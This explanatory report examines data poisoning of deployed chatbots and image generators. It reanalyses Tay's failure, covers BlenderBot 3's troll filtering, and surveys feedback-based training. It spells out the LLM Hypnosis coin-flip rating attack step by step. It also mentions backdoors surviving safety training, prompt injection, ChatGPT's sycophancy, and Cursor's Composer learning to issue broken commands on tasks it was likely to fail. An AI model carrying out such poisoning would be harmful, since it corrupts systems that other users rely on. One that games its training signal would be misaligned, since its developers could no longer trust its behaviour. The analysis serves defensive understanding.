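# Data poisoning of deployed chatbots and image generators: Tay, PoisonGPT and Nightshade

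## How chatbots and image generators learn, and where outsiders can interfere

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generates signatures for spotting computer worms. Data poisoning matters more now that companies train chatbots and image generators on material from the open web, where anyone can publish. Three examples come up often: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day; PoisonGPT, a language model with a false fact written into it; and Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to spoil the training of image generators. The outsider interfered at a different place in each case, and PoisonGPT involved no poisoned data, though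 people tend to call all three data poisoning.

### From web pages to a chatbot

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. A chatbot is a language model with some further training and an interface where people can type. The model's predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six models. The smallest has about a billion weights and takes up 2.2 gigabytes, while the largest has about 379 billion and takes up 758 gigabytes.

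The model starts with arbitrary weights. A program gives it a stretch of text, compares its guess at each token with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly toward values that would have made the guess better. After trillions of tokens, the model produces fluent text and repeats much of what its training text asserted. The procedure never checks whether that text is true. The K2 Team left most of the machine-written part of its data unverified, reasoning that a slip such as 2+2=5 is one bad token among many good ones. That seems right for honest mistakes, which push the model in different directions, but a poisoner's mistakes all push it in the same direction.

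Much of the training text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of pages. Developers then clean the text, and the usual steps, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), include favouring sources such as Wikipedia and books and removing duplicate web addresses and documents. The K2 Team also graded 7.75 billion web documents with three automatic classifiers and kept the highest grade for each, so a page needed a good grade from only one classifier to count as good. Filters like these catch junk, but a planted page in decent prose would probably get through.

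Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, on general data. Continued training is any later round that updates an existing model on new data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a model whose data and code are public. The model is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material and another 50 to 100 billion to get it used to long documents. It then trains on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that succeed. These last rounds use far less data than pretraining, but they do much to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions.

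The developer then releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or as a file of weights that anyone can download. After that, the weights don't change until someone trains the model again.

### From captioned pictures to an image generator

A text-to-image model learns from pictures with captions. In diffusion, now the dominant method, a program adds random noise to each picture, and training adjusts the model's weights until it can remove the noise using the caption as a guide. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a user's words, to produce a new picture.

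Web captions mostly come from alt text, the description in a page's code that appears when an image fails to load. Alt text is often short and sometimes wrong, as *Lens* (2026) points out. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagram whose original caption is a single line about the three basic organs of a plant. Captioning models described a pink flower, a taproot and a set of labelled parts in the same image. Aubin and colleagues cut their dataset from 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million by removing small, unattractive, unsafe, watermarked and duplicate images, then had machines rewrite all the remaining captions. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports a similar reduction, from roughly 10 billion pairs to about 1.3 billion. If someone plants a picture with a false caption, rewriting may keep the caption from reaching the model, but the picture may still reach it.

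Chatbots and image generators turn each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a "feature space" where similar things lie close together. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured distances between words in such a space and counted two words as related when the distance was below 4.8, a threshold they based on the distances between synonyms. "Puppy" and "wolf" both count as related to "dog". Pictures have positions too, and Nightshade depends on being able to move a picture's position a long way while the picture still looks much the same to a person.

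Image generators also go through continued training, partly to save money. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, at about $600,000, and developers commonly update an old model instead of training a new one. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a second round of training on only 9 million pairs. A poisoned picture that was missed in the first collection may therefore be included in a later, much smaller one.

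### Where an outsider can act

The easiest way for an outsider to interfere is to publish something online. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that might end up in it. This method is unreliable because an outsider does not choose which pages a crawler collects or which ones survive the cleaning. NIST describes a more reliable method. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content.

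Users can influence training more directly. According to OpenAI's policy page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out (business customers are opted out by default). People's ratings of answers can also be used in later rounds of training, and NIST notes that developers may deliberately gather this material from a large number of participants. An outsider needs an account and time to contribute, though the company still decides what to keep.

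An attacker can avoid data filters entirely by changing a model's weights directly. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result for others to use. *From Tokens To Agents* stresses that open weights do not mean open data. People who download the altered model often have no record of what it was trained on, which makes the change hard for them to notice. Further training on good data may not repair the model either. NIST cites research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger at will, persisted through later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

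Outsiders can also interfere after training. Many chatbots fetch web pages or documents when a user asks a question and add them to the model's input, a practice called retrieval. Whoever controls a fetched page controls part of the input for that answer, but the model's weights do not change.

### What counts as data poisoning

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. This definition is usefully narrower than ordinary usage. A poison sample is a single item made for the attack, such as a document, an image with its caption, or a rating.

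Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might write normally until it receives a particular string, then produce gibberish. Someone who controls the weights can install a backdoor without touching the original training data. Poisoning often involves no trigger. If an image generator has learned from enough pictures of cats with "dog" in the caption, everyone who asks for a dog gets a cat.

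Model editing alters a specific fact or behaviour by changing a trained model's weights directly, without further training data. The closest category in NIST's taxonomy is model poisoning, which covers any attack in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. The name makes it easy to confuse with data poisoning, but an edit adds no bad document to the training data, so even a careful search of that data will not detect it.

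Text planted for retrieval is harder to distinguish from poisoned training data, because the same web page can serve as both. A chatbot may fetch it today, and a crawler may collect it to train next year's model. The model learns nothing from retrieval, although *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists it alongside pretraining and fine-tuning among the tasks that attackers poison, and many people talk this way. In principle, one can tell the cases apart by deleting the page and every copy of it. The bad answers will stop if they came from what the chatbot fetched and continue if they came from the model's weights.

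Prompt injection also works without any learning. An attacker plants text instructing the model to disregard its existing instructions and do something else. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection when the text arrives inside a document or web page instead of from the user. It traces the weakness to a basic feature of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

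Poisoners also differ in their goals. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, while what NIST calls availability poisoning degrades the model across the board. Availability poisoning usually shows up in developers' routine performance tests. Targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against, since a model can score as well as ever on general tests and still give one wrong answer about one company. Some poisoners want their work to be noticed. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a deterrent against developers who take pictures without permission, and it can deter them only if they know about it.

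### Shares and counts

The amount of poison can mean the number of poisoned samples or the poisoning rate, which is their share of the training data. In a corpus of one million documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.025%, or one in 4,000. In a corpus of one billion, they make up 0.000025%, or one in four million, although the attacker has done the same work. Among the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2 Team graded, the share would be about 0.000003%.

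Much of the older research measured poisoning as a share of the training data. Shan and colleagues quote the accepted figures for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. An attacker needed to poison more than about 5% of the data for a backdoor and about 20% for general damage. One backdoor attack on an image generator needed half of the dataset. Even at 5%, an attacker targeting a model trained on a billion documents would have to write 50 million of them and get them all collected. On this view, the more training data a model has, the harder it is to poison.

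The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added 250 poisoned documents to the training data of language models of four sizes and got a working backdoor in each. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Within that range of sizes, extra clean data gave little protection against this kind of backdoor, so a low poisoning rate does not by itself show that a model is safe.

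The best-known cases came in at three different points:

| Case | Point of entry | What the outsider supplied | Kind of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Conversations with users | Messages to the chatbot | Data poisoning, as NIST classifies it |
| PoisonGPT | The weights file that others download | An altered model | Model editing |
| Nightshade | Images collected from the web | Altered pictures | Data poisoning |

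## Tay: what users did to Microsoft's chatbot in 2016

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted a stream of racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. Many of the worst messages came from a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which it could do without learning anything. If users taught Tay to talk that way, as is usually claimed, it would be an early case of data poisoning on a public system, but the evidence for this is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests.

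### How Microsoft described Tay

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay to chat like a 19-year-old American. It was meant to amuse people aged 18 to 24 on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, and Microsoft hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. TechRadar's *We played 'Would You Rather' with Tay, Microsoft's AI chat bot* quotes Microsoft as saying it built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and by using AI and "editorial" from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had anonymised the public data. Parts of Tay clearly ran on scripts. To play "Would you rather?", TechRadar's writer had to ask "Would you prefer?" because the word "rather" set off one of Tay's built-in games.

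Microsoft promised that Tay would learn but explained very little about how. Kati London, who led its development, told BuzzFeed News that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets", meaning that the replies would suit the person better. When asked how this worked, London called it "part of the special sauce". According to Tay's web page, which a commenter copied onto the product-listing site Product Hunt, the learning was meant to make the user's experience more personal. Fortune reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, and TechRadar listed some of what Tay tracked: nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status.

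These descriptions mostly fit a memory of each user that Tay would use when talking to that user. For poisoning, one user's language would have to appear in replies to other people. Microsoft may also have meant that Tay learned in this way. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company would keep "evolving that experience based on what they are seeing", but this could equally describe employees reading conversations and making changes by hand.

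*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes Tay more technically, drawing on what the XiaoIce team had published. XiaoIce and Tay could store past conversations, search them for situations like the current one and rank the possible answers. The XiaoIce team claimed that its stored scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations. On this description, Tay worked quite differently from a modern language model, which composes its answer token by token. Poisoning Tay could have been as simple as getting an offensive message into the store of possible answers, so that Tay would later send it to someone else.

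### From launch to shutdown

Tay posted its first greeting on the morning of 23 March. On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, used tweets and message-board posts to reconstruct what happened next. At 11:00 someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. These users spent the next several hours trying to get Tay to say outrageous things. Thomas found that their attempts were more or less random and saw no sign that they knew how Tay worked.

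At about 16:50 a Twitter user came across the command "repeat after me". If someone typed those words, Tay would reply in agreement and then post whatever the person typed next. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that the trick worked. Thomas does not give a time zone, but the instructions were available for roughly the last seven hours of Tay's run if the times are Eastern, or roughly the last four if they are Pacific.

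Tay soon began praising Hitler and calling for genocide. Besides the command, people misused Tay's ability to circle a face in a photograph and add a caption. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows an example in which a user sent a picture of Hitler. CNNMoney reported that others tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements.

Just after midnight, Tay signed off with a tweet saying that humans needed sleep. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is about 100 a minute over 16 hours. Nobody could have read them all live, but a few people checking a sample would have quickly noticed the problem.

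Microsoft offered two explanations on 24 March. In a statement reprinted by The Verge, it called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, reported in MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Only the first explanation attributes the responses to Tay's learning, since the second could describe the misuse of any feature.

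On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee attributed the tweets to a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and admitted a "critical oversight". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that Lee never specified what Microsoft had overlooked. The word "coordinated" is fair for the evening, when people were following shared instructions, but it overstates how organized users were in the earlier hours.

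Tay came back on 30 March, apparently by accident, and Microsoft quickly took it down again. In December the company introduced a successor, Zo, whose manner Fortune (2016) compared to the old advice to say nothing if you can't say something nice. Zo stayed on social networks until 2019. It shut down talk of politics and religion, and if a user kept pressing, it left the conversation with "im better than u bye" (IEEE Spectrum, *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation*, 2019). Avoiding topics would have helped whether Tay had learned its offensive language or only echoed it, so we can't infer from Zo's design which Microsoft thought had happened.

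### The case that users poisoned Tay

The most detailed version of the standard account comes from MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry on Tay in MITRE ATLAS, numbered AML.CS0009, breaks the attack into four steps:

1. The attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages.
2. They exploited a feedback loop, since Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data.
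3. They skewed Tay's dataset towards racist and offensive language, using "repeat after me" to do it.
4. Tay's algorithms began to generate such language, and Tay repeated it unprompted to innocent users.

If all four steps happened, this was data poisoning by any reasonable definition. MITRE provides no logs or measurements for the third and fourth steps, which are the ones that matter.

MITRE may still have had good information. Microsoft helped to develop the catalogue's predecessor, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that the company had drawn on its experience with Tay. Perhaps someone who had seen the logs helped to write the entry. But an early draft, which survives on a *Case Studies Page* listing attacks on real systems, makes this harder to believe. It already describes the feedback loop and the poisoned training data, but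 it cites only Lee's apology and doesn't mention "repeat after me". The current entry says attackers used that command to skew the dataset, although an echo command is on its face a rival explanation for the tweets.

Other writers have repeated the story with more confidence. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay learned racist remarks from users until it began to produce them on its own. IEEE Spectrum acknowledged the command but added that Tay "internalized" some of what the trolls taught it, citing one strange reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, still lists Tay first among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

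The two best-known academic papers don't supply the missing evidence because they address other questions. Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets by different users to see how people talked about Tay. Some users saw it as a victim of human nastiness and others as a warning about dangerous machines. Neff and Nagy say they aren't trying to explain how or why Tay became antisocial. They do write that its learning algorithms replicated Twitter's racism and sexism very quickly, but they didn't test this.

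*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) examines the ethics of Tay as "learning software", meaning software that changes its program in response to its interactions. It argues that developers who expose such software to the public take on an extra burden of care. Ordinary software stays fixed after release, so someone can usually trace an error to the code that caused it. With learning software this may be impossible, and the developer should expect surprises. The paper also notes that it is unclear whether Microsoft knew of the vulnerability before the launch, or how closely it was monitoring Tay.

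The advice about monitoring seems sound to me whatever went wrong, but the diagnosis depends on the claim that Tay learned from its users. If a developer had written a rule telling Tay to echo users, this was an ordinary software failure, and a tester could have found it in a minute by typing "repeat after me" followed by an insult.

### What the command explains

Thomas first suggested that the command could have poisoned Tay. In this theory, Tay added each dictated sentence to its language system, where it became available for later conversations and was reinforced by further trolling. Thomas withdrew the claim in an update to the same post after finding no sign that Tay had used the dictated text again. As far as Thomas could see, Tay repeated the words once, after the prompt, and users then spread the result through retweets and screenshots.

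The timing fits this revised view. People on 4chan fed Tay abuse for nearly six hours before anyone found the command, and Thomas saw no effect on Tay beyond replies that amused them. The worst tweets came once users could dictate them. This is fairly good evidence that Tay wasn't learning from one minute to the next, but it doesn't rule out slower learning. If Tay updated every few hours, for example, the effects of the early abuse would have appeared only in the evening, when dictated tweets were everywhere.

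In an exchange reproduced in a BuzzFeed News article, a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then got the remark by typing "repeat after me". According to the article, this person joined in after word had spread that Tay would say almost anything. So Tay's ordinary replies could still avoid the subject at that stage, and the command bypassed them. This is only one exchange, but it fits badly with the article's own claim that Tay had absorbed the hatred.

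Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist whose tweets had first drawn Thomas's attention to the command, reached a similar conclusion in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He reports that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". He also explains why so many people believed otherwise. Users would dictate a sentence to Tay and then take a screenshot of only its reply, so anyone who saw the picture without the thread would think that Tay had come up with the sentence itself.

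Ottenheimer calls the command a backdoor, but it probably came from a rule that a programmer wrote and not from anything in Tay's training.

In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas looked for the source of that rule and concluded that Microsoft had used ALICE or a similar library and failed to remove an old rule. ALICE is a free chatbot program that runs on hand-written rules in a language called AIML, each of which pairs a pattern in the user's message with a response. Thomas had found entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a public collection of ALICE rules.

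"Smoking gun" is too strong for what Thomas found. In that public collection, "repeat after me" produces a complaint about word games, and in the online version of ALICE it produced only three dots. The rule for "repeat this" is the one that echoes the user's words, so Microsoft would have had to change the rule or write its own. Thomas also had no access to Tay's code. Microsoft may even have added the command deliberately, as another game alongside "Would you rather?" and the photo captions. But the argument about poisoning doesn't depend on ALICE, because hand-written rules clearly controlled some of Tay's behaviour, and such rules are well suited to copying text on request.

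The command probably accounts for most of Tay's notorious tweets, but not all of them. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and attributed "many" of the nastiest ones to copying, and The Washington Post also wrote of "many". Ottenheimer's "almost always" is a stronger claim, but the evidence published with it was a small sample that Ottenheimer describes as non-random. Thomas and Ottenheimer were also working from each other's findings, so they don't count as two independent checks. Microsoft had spent hours deleting the worst tweets, which made the original threads harder to find.

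### The replies that nobody dictated

The best-known exception, reported in IEEE Spectrum, is Tay's reply to a user who asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The conversation up to then had been unremarkable, and nobody had told Tay to repeat anything. The Verge took this and similar replies as a sign that some of the bad material was "sinking in".

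Another possible explanation is that the Gervais reply came from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay before any troll spoke to it. Public data contains many arguments that mention Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism together. Thomas reads the reply as an ordinary mistake by a program that joins associated words without understanding them. He suggests that if someone had asked Tay whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. That reply would have seemed odd but drawn little attention.

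A BuzzFeed News reporter who had a week with Tay before its launch asked whether it would kill baby Hitler, and Tay answered "Of course". That answer is harmless, and one of the comedians may have written it, but it shows that Hitler's name was in Tay's material before the public arrived. Tay also gave the reporter plenty of nonsense, such as "true and not true" when asked what people should know about it, which shows that badly fitting answers were already normal.

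On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review made a mild remark about Tay's failure to choose between Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, and Tay posted a crude line about rape. The line could be an early effect of the trolls, but it could equally have come from something Microsoft's filters had missed in the original data.

Tay posted so many tweets that a few terrible ones were likely even if it learned nothing from users. If one reply in a thousand came out offensive because of something in the original data, 96,000 tweets would include about 96 offensive replies, far more than the handful journalists shared that users hadn't dictated. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but the point holds for any plausible rate. Thousands of people were also asking Tay about Hitler, race and feminism and keeping the worst answers, which made offensive replies more likely to surface.

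Tay's contradictions also don't show whether it was learning from that day's users. The Verge found that within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now". It gave both an admiring and an insulting reply about Caitlyn Jenner, and nobody had dictated either one. A store of remarks by many different people would produce this mixture, whether the remarks came from the original public data or from that day's users. A steady drift towards hostility would be better evidence of learning, but the published examples can't show one because there are too few and most lack times.

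Microsoft may have made some of the changes in Tay's answers that day. At one point Tay seemed to express support for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign aimed at women in the video game industry. Later it gave several people nearly identical answers, including "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post thought that Tay's staff had stepped in, while Thomas attributed the answers to a rule for handling trolls. If the Post was right, people were editing Tay while the public was talking to it, so a change in its answers during the day doesn't prove that it had learned from users.

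Users could still have poisoned a chatbot in 2016. Thomas quotes a programmer whose own bot turned "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The programmer traced this in the logs to messages from one particularly vitriolic person. After some months of other conversations, the bot was less racist but still relapsed occasionally. This case is small and informal, but it shows a link between what a user typed and what the bot later said to other people, which the Tay story lacks.

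### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft has never published the data it used to build Tay. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticizes the company for identifying the data only as "public data", which leaves outsiders unable to check it for bias or errors. Microsoft also has not explained whether Tay updated itself during the day, whether it could use one person's messages as replies to another, or whether text that users dictated went into the same store as ordinary conversation.

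A commenter under Thomas's first post claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft and to have left over the direction of the project. The commenter wrote that "Tay is a search engine" and had nothing to do with AI. Thomas had no way to verify this. The description is consistent with Neff and Nagy's account of a program that searches stored conversations and ranks the answers, but it doesn't settle the main question, because a search engine can return bad results from what was in its index on the first day or from what people added afterwards.

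Microsoft could settle the question if it still has the right files, the most useful being a copy of Tay from the morning of 23 March. Engineers could ask that copy whether Ricky Gervais is an atheist, many times if its answers varied, and compare the results with those from a copy saved at the shutdown. If the morning copy gave the same reply about as often, the trolls did not cause it. If only the later copy gave it, the engineers would still need a record of staff edits to check that users, not employees, had caused the change.

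Logs could also show whether individual tweets resulted from poisoning. For each offensive reply, Microsoft would need the message just before it and a record of whether the reply came from a rule, a comedian's script, the original public data or something a user had typed that day. If a reply began as one user's message and later went to a different user who hadn't used the "repeat after me" command, that would be evidence of poisoning. Counting such replies would show how much poisoning there was.

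It is also possible that the trolls poisoned a dataset without poisoning Tay. Microsoft may have kept that day's conversations to train a later version, as companies now do with some chatbot conversations. In that case the abuse entered the training data, but Microsoft withdrew Tay before the data could affect anything it said. That would be an attempted poisoning, and the tweets that made Tay famous would have had another cause.

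## Chatbots that learn from their users after Tay

The better-documented chatbots since Tay have learned from their users in rounds. First, people talk to the chatbot or rate its answers, which is the only step in which outsiders take part. The company then selects some of this material, trains an updated model on it, tests the result and releases it to everyone.

Each later step can weaken an attack. If a chatbot learned instantly, trolls would see within seconds whether a trick had worked, and they could refine it or pass it on, as they did with Tay's "repeat after me" command. Someone who poisons a training round may wait weeks for the result, and the company can delete the material in the meantime. The effect is also hard to predict. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a preference between answers shapes a model less directly than a numerical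 reward does. Selection may then discard the poison, and testing may catch a model that behaves badly.

None of this stops a patient attacker whose material looks ordinary, and an attack that gets through reaches every user. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, describes how such an attack might work. Without access to the company's own systems, attackers could coax a chatbot into subtly biased answers, give those answers a thumbs up, and repeat this until the model shifts toward the bias.

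### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022, partly to collect data for this kind of learning. The largest version had 175 billion weights, and the chatbot could search the web and keep notes on the person it was talking to. Adults in the United States could rate any of its messages with a thumbs up or down and give a reason for a thumbs down. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the plan "continual learning", but explained in a footnote that training would happen in large batches and that "the model is not updated online".

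*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and given uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden was president. The remarks resembled Tay's, but Meta hadn't yet retrained the model on anything its users had typed, so they must have come from its original training, from web pages it had looked up or from the conversation itself.

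Meta (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of BlenderBot 3's responses as inappropriate, based on feedback covering 260,000 messages. That is close to the hypothetical rate of one in a thousand used above for Tay, although BlenderBot 3 had a safety filter. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the responses painful but defended the public test as necessary for building sturdier chatbots, according to Fortune (2022).

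### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta's researchers expected some users to feed the chatbot bad material on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of filtering it out. The researchers started with messages that paid workers had reliably labelled as safe or unsafe. They gave each simulated user about ten of these messages, made half of the users trolls and changed the trolls' labels. They then trained a small model on the simulated users' labels to sort messages into safe and unsafe.

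An ordinary troll reversed 80% of the labels. A "lazy troll" often labelled at random, and a "safe troll" labelled everything safe. A "gaslight troll" submitted only offensive messages that were hard to recognise, such as ones without swear words, and labelled them all safe.

To find suspect labels, Ju and colleagues split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part and had it predict the labels in the part it hadn't seen. They repeated this for each part. When the prediction disagreed with the user's label, one method dropped that label. Another dropped everything from any user whose labels disagreed too often, and a third combined the two. A softer method gave each label a score:

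score = α × (model's agreement with this label) + (1 − α) × (average agreement with the user's other labels)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a label counts relative to the person's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5 and someone calls a message safe when the model gives a 90% chance that it is unsafe, so the agreement is 0.1. If agreement on the person's other labels averages 0.9, the score is 0.5, but if it averages 0.3, the score is 0.2. A cutoff of 0.4 would keep the label in the first case and drop it in the second.

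The table gives the share of clean test messages that the trained model got wrong, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

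Dropping both came fairly close to perfect removal against ordinary trolls. Nearly half of the labels it flagged were correct, but the model still did much better than with no filter.

All three filters did worse against gaslight trolls than no filtering. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of those subtle messages, so the model had little from which to learn that the trolls' labels were wrong. This is the more worrying result for poisoning, because a serious attacker would probably resemble a gaslight troll more than someone who reverses labels indiscriminately. An attacker with a single target could also earn a good score by rating everything else honestly.

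Ju and colleagues also tried the softer method on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It identified bad messages better when it considered the sender's other messages. The simulated tests used only 200 training messages, and few public chatbots would have as many trolls as helpers, so the percentages matter less than the ranking of the methods.

Meta eventually retrained the chatbot on its users' conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe the result, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 60,000 of the 228,000 conversations they analysed met that test. Many people in the adversarial conversations still rated the chatbot honestly. Paid reviewers judged that 81% of the replies these people liked were good,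 compared with 92% in ordinary conversations.

Xu and colleagues used the ratings to train a second model to judge whether a reply was good. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on all the users' ratings, and 82.0% after they removed suspected trolls. When trained on paid workers' ratings instead, it was right 88.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many ratings.

In a test, Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of the chatbot to imitate everything its users had typed, which is roughly what people say happened to Tay. The share of replies that the judging model scored as good fell from 83% to 79%. When they instead used the judging model to encourage better replies and discourage worse ones, the share rose to 90%. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of the finished chatbot's replies as good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. The trolls' conversations also showed Meta where its safety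 filter was failing.

### Current practice

Systems newer than BlenderBot use feedback in different ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward or penalise the model's answers during training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and found that the model had become too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

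OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main signal that had kept this behaviour in check. Nobody was attacking ChatGPT, so this was not poisoning, but ordinary users' ratings probably helped change how the chatbot treated everyone.

OpenAI's review process also failed. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automatic tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. User ratings had helped cause the problem, so asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect it. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day.

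*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, collects users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, and uses them to update the model's weights as often as every five hours. Automatic tests check each version before release. This schedule leaves little time for close human review, but each update draws on billions of tokens, so one user's contribution is tiny.

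Cursor's training loop has already failed without an attacker. The company used to discard examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so those failures never counted against it. Composer therefore learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those failures. An attacker who knew which examples a company discards might find similar gaps.

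Researchers are also finding ways to train chatbots on conversations without ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on a fixed collection of real conversations and proposed continual updates as the next step. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the message a person sends after an answer, since a complaint or correction suggests that the answer was bad. An attacker could poison a model trained this way just by replying to it.

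In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an AI agent improved from 21.3 points to 28.95 on a benchmark even when simulated users were set to give misleading written comments on 80% of tasks. However, the numerical scores that came with the comments stayed accurate, and the agent reached 29.10 with scores alone. The agent apparently didn't need useful comments, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker also controlled the scores.

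### *LLM Hypnosis*

An attacker who can only rate answers seems to face an obvious obstacle, since the model has to produce the bad answer first. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, get around this with a coin flip. To make a model believe in an invented animal called a wag, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences. One describes the wag as an animal from the African jungle, and the other says it is not a recognised species.
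2. The attacker gives a thumbs up to the false sentence and a thumbs down to the true one.
3. The company includes these ratings in its next round of training.
4. The updated model is more likely to describe the wag as real, even when nobody mentions a coin.

The coin flip makes both answers about equally likely. If the model always gave the false answer to this prompt, a thumbs up would change it very little, and if it never did, there would be nothing to reward. Adding "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt ties the false answer more closely to the question other people will ask.

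Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. One person could probably produce 200 ratings in a day. On a two-option multiple-choice test, the model picked the false claim about the wag 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% when the attack prompt had included the question.

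These figures are less alarming than they look. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the simpler attack mostly made the model uncertain. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the model reverted to its old answers about wags, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

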